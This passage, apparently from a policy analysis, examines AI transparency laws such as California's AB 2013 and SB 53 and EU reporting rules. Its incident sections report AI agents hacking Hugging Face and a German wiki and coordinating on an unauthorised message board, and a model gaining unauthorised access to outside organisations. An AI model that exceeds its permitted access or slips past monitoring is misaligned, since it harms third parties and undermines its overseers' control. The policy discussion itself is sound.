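Johnston also suspects that Anthropic left out at least one source. In 2024, the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" and scan them, but its summary doesn't mention scanned books. It should have mentioned them only if Anthropic used the scans to train a model it released, which outsiders can't easily find out.

These summaries may have set the standard for other developers. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reported that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the largest companies posted, and would probably base their own summaries on it. In July, Thinking Machines Lab released a model trained on 45 trillion tokens. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the model's training-data documentation had "almost nothing of interest in it".

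### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its own summary the next day. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called that summary "high-level, limited" and said that it revealed no trade secrets. But it feared that California would demand more, and asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case went on.

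xAI's first argument is that the law would take its property. The Fifth Amendment says that the government can't take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. Its example is a model trained on legal documents. Many developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a site that republishes legal material. If a developer had to name Justia, rivals could go and collect the same data.

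This is close to Halliburton's argument in the Wyoming case that competitors could work out a formula from the names of its ingredients. It is plausible for an unusual data source, but much less so for "publicly available data", which every large developer uses.

Two Supreme Court cases provide most of the law on this question. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the EPA data about its pesticides, and the Court held that it could have a claim for data submitted while federal law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted after the law changed. The test is roughly whether a company had good reason at the time to expect that the government would let it keep the secret.

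The other case, *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), applies when a regulation interferes with property without seizing it. Courts weigh how much money the owner loses, what kind of action the government took and why, and whether the owner had invested with the reasonable expectation that no such rule would apply.

xAI's strongest point under *Penn Central* is probably about expectations, because AB 2013 reaches back to systems released before it existed. The company began developing its models in March and April 2023, the bill appeared in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. xAI couldn't have known about the law when it released Grok-1 in November 2023. But it released Grok-4 in July 2025, about ten months after the governor had signed, so it's harder to argue that the duty to describe that model's data came as a surprise. The line isn't perfectly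 clean, since xAI may have used some of the same data for both.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI had grounds to expect secrecy even for its early models. California already required companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and nobody had a settled right to keep a general description of AI training data secret. Hattingh also doubts that disclosing such a description would harm xAI much, since a company can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how.

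xAI also makes a more ambitious argument, that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and therefore counts as an outright seizure. If a court agreed, California would have to pay without any weighing of the three factors. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument about a trade secret.

The precedent that most resembles fracking disclosure helps xAI somewhat. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required the disclosure of each cigarette brand's ingredients. The court thought the disclosures would make the recipes much easier to reverse engineer, and that a state should show more than a possible benefit before destroying valuable secrets. But AB 2013 requires a summary rather than an itemized list. The decision also came from a different circuit, so the courts hearing xAI's case don't have to follow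 it.

### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI's second argument is that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The outcome may depend on which of three tests the courts apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
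- The most lenient test covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. The state mainly has to show that the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

xAI argues that strict scrutiny applies because the law dictates what it must talk about. It also sees discrimination between viewpoints, since the law exempts aviation and military systems and its supporters hoped that disclosure would expose biased data. It adds that consumers care about how well a model works and would learn more from test results than from a list of datasets. In its view, only rivals have the expertise to use such a list.

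The third argument is that the law is too vague to obey. It doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and it refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it. Its list of twelve topics isn't complete. xAI said it couldn't tell whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries suggest that this complaint is fair, although both companies seem to have handled their own uncertainty by writing very little.

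California replies that the law requires ordinary factual information about a product, which can help people compare AI systems and understand where their biases and limits come from. It also says that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret that a high-level summary would reveal. Hattingh adds that collection dates can show where a model's knowledge is likely to be out of date, and that information about sources can help researchers judge whether a test's questions were in a model's training data.

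### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI showed it faced a real threat of enforcement, because it had disclosed as little as it could and the state wouldn't promise not to enforce the law against it. But xAI also had to show that it would probably win the case, and it failed to do so on all three of its arguments.

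Bernal accepted that datasets might in principle qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It conceded that many of them use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Judges can examine such material in private, as the Wyoming Supreme Court noted in the fracking case, though a company may still be reluctant to describe a secret in a lawsuit.

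Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. Bernal was inclined to use the most lenient test but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. The judge also rejected the argument about bias because the phrase xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

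xAI came closest to winning on this point. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but left open whether they would turn out to be of much use, or whether the law went further than it needed to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that AB 2013 is constitutional.

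Bernal was less troubled by the vagueness claim. He reasoned that xAI seemed to understand the word "dataset", since it had used the word throughout its own complaint, and that the twelve listed topics give a company a good idea of what to write about even if the list is incomplete. He left other questions, including the difference between "train" and "develop", until there was more evidence.

The less detail California's law requires, the easier it is for the state to argue that no company has to reveal a trade secret. Sokhansanj thought xAI's property claim would become much weaker if the attorney general accepted summaries like OpenAI's. But under intermediate scrutiny, the state also has to show that the summaries help consumers, and OpenAI's probably doesn't help them much. A rule requiring more detail would be more useful to consumers, but it would also strengthen xAI's claim that it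 was losing something valuable.

### The appeal and the climate ruling

xAI, now part of SpaceX, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily. Meanwhile, the law remains in force and the rest of the case is on hold.

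The court's choice of test could affect other disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten AI disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and perhaps disclosure laws on other subjects. Its interviewees think xAI will probably lose, but they all belong to groups that support the law. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, because it would depend more on how AB 2013 is written.

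Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a fairly good basis for suing over future disclosure rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, has asked the court to be more lenient than Bernal was. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute says laws promoting accurate information about products deserve relaxed review because they help people make informed decisions.

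The same appeals court had ruled on another set of California disclosure rules nine days before the hearing. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change.

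That ruling seems to help California with the more factual parts of AB 2013. A company's emissions are measurable facts, and so are the size of its datasets and the dates it collected them. Climate-related financial risk requires more judgement, so a duty to report it may look more like forcing a company to express an opinion. The nearest equivalent in AB 2013 is the description of how the datasets serve the system's purpose. The court also treated the climate duties separately, which suggests that it could keep most of AB 2013's twelve topics even if it objected to a few. This is only an inference from the result, and the two laws differ in other ways. Trade secrets, for example, are a much larger part of xAI's case.

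### The EU's form

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and fines are due to start in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

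OpenAI seems to have paid more attention to the second date, when fines were due to start, than to the first. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model came out but only days before the second date. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated a day earlier. OpenAI may have posted earlier copies without changing the version number, but the timing looks like that of the Colorado oil companies that filed once somebody was checking. OpenAI was on time for its next major model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

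The Astra summary is seven pages long. Comparing it with OpenAI's California page gives a rough idea of what the form adds, because the same company wrote both:

| Topic | California page, all systems | EU summary, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl |
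| Web crawler | Not named | GPTBot |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, partly from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Data from users | Used unless they opt out | Used from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Collection dates | About 2018 to the present | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data; other data up to August 2026 |

The form clearly led OpenAI to disclose more, though much of it is not very revealing. Few readers will have been surprised to see Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that AI developers commonly use.

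OpenAI told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives a starting date of March 2013 for crawled data. OpenAI didn't exist in 2013, so the earlier date probably refers to pages that somebody else had collected, or to the age of the pages. Both answers may be right, but a reader can't tell what either one measures. Companies filling in FracFocus forms had similar trouble when the form and the state's rule required them to report different concentrations.

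### How the form protects secrets

The EU's form has trade-secret protection built into its questions. Developers choose a size from three wide bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The top band has no upper limit, so developers tick the same box for 11 trillion tokens as for 100 trillion. They have to say whether they licensed data commercially and what type of data it was, but the form has no field for the sellers' names. They list other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

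These limits seem reasonable. A rival learns little from a ticked box for a wide range, and the public still finds out that a licence exists. The Commission's template requires more detail about websites. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content, though the requirement is lighter for smaller companies.

In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI didn't list any. It wrote that they included academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". It was similarly evasive about licences. OpenAI ticked "Other" for the question of whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. No other yes-or-no question on its form has that box. OpenAI explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to material such as archives.

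A developer might defend the first answer with Google's arguments about competitors and data poisoning, but OpenAI gave neither reason on the form. It filled in the field with a description, as if that answered the question.

The EU summaries are still much easier to compare than the Californian ones. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, uses the same sections and size bands as OpenAI's, so a researcher can set the two companies' answers side by side. But the researcher has no single registry to consult, since OpenAI publishes a separate PDF for each model.

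### Why nobody can count what is missing

When a fracking company withholds an ingredient, its disclosure usually lists "proprietary" or a similar term in place of the CAS number. Researchers could count these entries and estimate the weight of the withheld ingredients. The figures were imperfect, but they showed legislators roughly how large the problem was and whether it was growing.

The same calculation doesn't work for AB 2013. OpenAI's page has something about each of the twelve topics and marks nothing as secret. By the method researchers used for FracFocus, its withholding rate would be zero, even though it names no datasets. Most answers about sources in the California summaries resemble fracking entries such as "surfactant mixture", which can hide any number of chemicals.

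AB 2013's lack of a trade-secret exemption may have made this worse. Because a company can't withhold a source as a secret, one that wants to hide a source has a strong incentive to describe it too broadly for anyone to identify. A formal secrecy claim can at least be examined. Researchers could compare fracking companies' claims across forms, and Wyoming's regulator could reject an application that gave no good reason for secrecy. A company that writes "publicly available data" makes no secrecy claim for anyone to compare or reject.

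This comparison is an inference from two quite different industries, and companies used the fracking exemption very freely, so it doesn't follow that California should copy that exemption. A narrower one might let a developer withhold a source's name only if it marked the omission, gave a reason and told the state what it had left out. That would also answer xAI's complaint that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

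Researchers could instead score how specific each answer is, as the Transparency Index does. But they would have to decide for themselves what counts as a complete answer, and a low score wouldn't show whether the developer had withheld information or never recorded it.

The EU's field for domain names avoids part of this problem because it requires a specific kind of answer. A domain name identifies data less precisely than a CAS number identifies a chemical, since a website's contents change and a crawler may copy only some of them. But a reader can easily tell that "region-specific portals" isn't a domain name. A researcher could count how many developers listed their domains in their summaries, and the Commission could ask the other developers for theirs.

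## Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 comes close to the narrower exemption that might suit AB 2013. Developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they have to describe what they removed and explain why. They don't have to show the removed text to the state.

The law requires incident reports and safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union separately requires incident reports.

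### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

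The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. But the developer sets its own thresholds, and it has a reason to promise little because breaking its own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

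Two kinds of information go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All developers of these models must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't get the summaries or incident reports through a public-records request.

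The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
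- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A thief could therefore steal a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as no injury or catastrophe followed.

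SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of late changes. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none.

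### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, follows California's law closely. So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
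| Public documents | Framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Sent only to the state | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | Same as California | Same as California |
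| Outside reviewer with a right to the unredacted text | None named | None named | Independent auditor |
| First official incident summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although the law firm credits Illinois with going beyond California on this point.

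New York and Illinois will know better than California which companies their laws cover. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before operating in either state (for New York, see New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Illinois must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. SB 53 doesn't require California to keep such a list.

### Who checks a redaction

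All three laws, in nearly the same words, require the developer to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. California and New York don't assign anyone to decide whether a redaction was necessary. The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason for suspicion. Wyoming's oil and gas regulator, by contrast, received the secret ingredients along with each company's request to withhold them.

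Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking.

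The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that contains the redaction rule, so it could probably object to an unnecessary redaction. But the developer can also redact the auditor's report before publishing it and sending it to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can make permitted redactions there too. So the only outsider sure to see the full text may be an auditor that the developer chose and paid.

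The auditor doesn't directly check whether the developer reported every incident it should have, because the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the law. The auditor might still find a missing report, since it checks whether the developer follows its framework, which must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

Researchers can at least count marked redactions, which they can't do with AB 2013's summaries. But a developer writes its framework from scratch and can leave a sensitive detail out of the first draft, so a low count wouldn't show that the framework was open.

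### What can be known about SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California's first summary of critical incidents isn't due until 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must combine and anonymise the incident information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general will produce a similar report on whistleblowers. Neither report has to cover which developers published a framework, how complete the frameworks were or how much the developers redacted.

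An outsider could look for frameworks on developers' websites, but would struggle to calculate a compliance rate without a list of the companies covered. Coverage depends on revenue and on the computing power used in training, which companies often don't disclose. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology that, when recommending changes to the law's definitions, it should consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered.

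A high rate of publication wouldn't show that SB 53 had worked. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law passed, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. As with FracFocus, the law's effect would be clearest among companies that had previously published little or nothing.

### The EU's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models (those "with systemic risk") to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives more precise deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident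 Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers have up to 15 days to report other incidents, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

The Code also requires much more information than California does. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers that sign the Code must report the timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the model's role, the root cause and their response. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

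A separate rule, Article 73, covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in 2026 made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and that the office will receive serious incident reports about those systems.

Companies might hesitate to report incidents if they expect the reports to count against them. The Commission has said that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

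The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident from the spring of 2026, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. But a spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI met the reporting deadline.

The other case is the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may not have had to file one, because the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

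### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident, then gave a fuller account on 26 August, when it published its own findings alongside an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and it covers models still in internal use mostly through the confidential summaries. The public might therefore have learned nothing about the prototype from the required documents.

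Earlier public accounts of the incident had involved one or two agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's outside investigation found about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

Outsiders had limited access, however. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July (METR, 2026). A later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside that week. The investigators did provide one check that California's law lacks by stating that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely only on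 the company that made the redactions.

METR wants future investigators to have more access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on METR's post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators consider making such investigations compulsory after severe incidents.

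The EU's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If these were the requests Euronews reported, the office made its judgement before OpenAI published its technical report.

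Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty in applying the Act is that the prototype was never on the market.

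California's law may not have required a report either. The incident apparently caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceiving the developer could apply. The message board might count as a way around OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI could argue that its agents hadn't deceived it, or hadn't shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could also cite the exception for tests designed to elicit such deception, although a test of hacking ability isn't obviously one. If OpenAI sent the state a report, the public has no right to see it.

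### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the break-in and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Bonta said the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and it wants a court to order changes (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

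The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it was working to address its models' misaligned behaviour and that the lawsuit targeted a problem facing "every major AI lab".

The figure of 80 is presumably based on a much broader definition of an incident than SB 53's. California's first official summary could therefore contain few incidents, or none, without contradicting Bonta. Someone who read only the summary might get a very different impression of how often AI models misbehave.

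### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Voluntary databases use broader definitions and publish their cases. The AI Incident Database lets anyone submit a news story or other public account of harm involving AI. Its editors review submissions and group accounts of the same event. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies mainly on software that searches news articles. Both are useful for finding examples. The Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to watch incident databases for cases involving their own models.

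Neither method can find an incident that nobody has made public. Such databases probably also miss events that journalists consider too minor or technical to cover, or that happen where few journalists work.

As a result, the number of recorded cases can rise while harm falls. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in one year and 5% become public, so a database records 50. The next year only 800 happen, but reporters have become more interested in AI and 10% become public. The database now records 80, a rise of 60%, although the true number of incidents has fallen by 20%. A new reporting law or a famous case like Hugging Face could easily increase the share of incidents that become public. Real harm may also be rising, especially as more people use AI, but the count alone doesn't show how much of an increase comes from more harm and how much from more reporting.

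The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in would probably be a single entry whether two or 700 agents took part. Counting agents or messages instead would give a number hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Official counts will also have gaps. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own reporting duty, even if that rule doesn't require any report to the state. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI.

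Statisticians can sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two incomplete lists. If a state had 40 incident reports, a public database had 30 cases, and 10 appeared in both, the state would have a third of the database's cases. If its 40 reports also covered a third of all incidents, the total would be about 120. But the method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Famous incidents would probably be on both, which would make the estimate too low. Outsiders also couldn't match the cases if the state published only anonymised totals.

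### Why an incident report is harder to check than an ingredient list

A fracking form describes a job at a specific location, and other people usually know the well exists. This let SkyTruth and Bloomberg estimate the share of wells missing from FracFocus, and let auditors in Colorado find hundreds of overdue disclosures. The listed ingredients must also add up to the whole fluid, so a reader can sometimes notice that part of the mass is missing. An inspector who doubts the list can ask the supplier for its records or test a sample.

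There is no equivalent list of AI incidents that should have been reported. The evidence is often in the developer's logs, and the developer may not have understood or even noticed what happened. A company that files no reports may have had no incidents, or it may have had some and missed them, decided they didn't meet the definition, or hidden them.

Incident reporting rules can penalise companies that monitor their models well. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but it still depends on what the developer knows. The EU's Code addresses part of the problem by requiring companies that sign it to look for incidents and to let users and other outsiders report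 them.

Late reports are also harder to detect under SB 53. Colorado's regulator could compare the date of a fracking job with the date of the form. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an AI incident, but its list of required information includes the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. The Office of Emergency Services could ask for the discovery date on its form, but it would usually have to take the developer's word for it.

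Whistleblowers are therefore more important in AI than in fracking, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is missing. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

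## Which features of the registry carry over to AI, and which do not

A legislature could copy parts of FracFocus almost unchanged for an AI registry, but other parts work only because chemicals and wells are easy to identify. The ratings in this table are judgements based on evidence from both industries, since nobody seems to have tried a registry like FracFocus on AI models. "Strong" means the feature should do much the same job for AI, "partial" that it would do some of that job, and "weak" that it depends on something AI mostly lacks.

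| Feature | Evidence from fracking | Nearest AI equivalent | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | A common form let researchers compare more than 100,000 fracturing jobs | The EU's template for training-data summaries | Strong |
| Shared identifiers | CAS numbers let the EPA match chemicals that companies had named differently | Model names and version numbers, which each developer chooses | Partial |
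| Bulk data | SkyTruth could search for diesel only after collecting thousands of forms | None; developers post separate documents | Strong |
| Duties on upstream suppliers | Colorado makes manufacturers report ingredients that operators don't know | Documents that EU developers owe to businesses using their models | Partial |
| Separating contents from recipe | The new layout didn't produce complete forms, but California's duty to name every ingredient did | Size bands and lists of web domains in the EU's template | Partial |
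| Review of secrecy claims | Wyoming rejected some claims once it demanded more facts | Marked redactions in state safety laws, which Illinois will have an auditor read | Strong |
| A second source | Auditors used FracFocus to find 675 Colorado wells with no state disclosure | News reports, outside tests and the developer's own product pages | Weak |
| Penalties | Late filing in Colorado fell from over a third of forms to 5% after the regulator announced enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million under state safety laws | Partial |

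### One form and one file

Fixed fields make filings easier to compare, and this is as true for AI as for fracking. Most of the team behind the first Transparency Index later proposed a standard report for foundation models in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard 2024). The team first looked at the reports that social media companies publish. Those companies had largely chosen their own measures, and outsiders could rarely verify the figures. The team wanted every AI developer to answer the same questions, set by someone other than the developers, and to explain how it had obtained each figure. The team also examined six laws and voluntary codes, some still drafts, and found that none required more than 30 of the Index's 100 items.

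New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already requires developers to publish seven facts about each new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. These would fit easily into a database, but readers could not use them to judge whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, but can choose the format. The Act lets the responsible state office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York might be able to add more useful fields without another law.

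Bulk data would be just as useful for AI. In 2024, NTIA suggested that the federal government could make AI disclosures accessible, much as it does company accounts through the Securities and Exchange Commission's EDGAR database. Such data would have helped in 2023, when researchers found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) reports that poor documentation made it hard to identify which other models had used the collection. If every developer had named its datasets in one public file, a single search would have identified those models, much as SkyTruth's search did for diesel.

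### Naming a model is easier than naming what it does

Worth and colleagues also tried to trace 54 AI systems from recent incidents to the models inside them. They couldn't identify a model for 29 of the systems, many of which handled self-driving, facial recognition or recommendations. The models in the other 25 scored an average of two out of ten for disclosing their data, and nine scored zero. The researchers relied on public documents and chose incidents whose reports mentioned data, so the sample isn't typical of all AI. Still, even a good model card wouldn't have helped someone investigating one of the 29 untraceable systems, because they couldn't have known which card to look up.

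A unique identifier for each model release would solve much of this problem if companies had to disclose which release they were using. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by Werbach that goes further by registering individual AI agents. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. A fuller tier would record its function, the company responsible for it, the data it can access and its degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections to encourage registration.

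Such an identifier is more like a well's number than a CAS number, because investigators can use it to learn whom to ask but not what they will find. Datasets are harder to number. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint for a file, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Two developers who filter the same web archive differently would therefore get different fingerprints, even if their data overlapped almost completely. A registry could instead number the original source and its date, and have developers describe their filtering separately. Nobody has a comparable numbering scheme for behaviours such as deceiving a user.

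### Suppliers, recipes and secrets

Colorado's arrangement suits part of the AI supply chain well. A chemical supplier registers a product once, and operators then select it from the state's list. An AI developer could likewise register a model once, and a bank that used it could report just the model's identifier.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers register their most advanced models before release and that businesses be required to verify that any such model they use is on the register. A developer that did not register a model would risk losing customers as well as paying a fine.

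The registry model carries over only partly to AI, because a bank that uses a developer's model can change what the model does by training it further, connecting it to customer records or letting it send payments. The developer can't describe the finished system, so the bank would need to report its own changes. Developers also have suppliers, including companies that sell them training data, and a rule like Colorado's could require those suppliers to tell the state anything the developer doesn't know.

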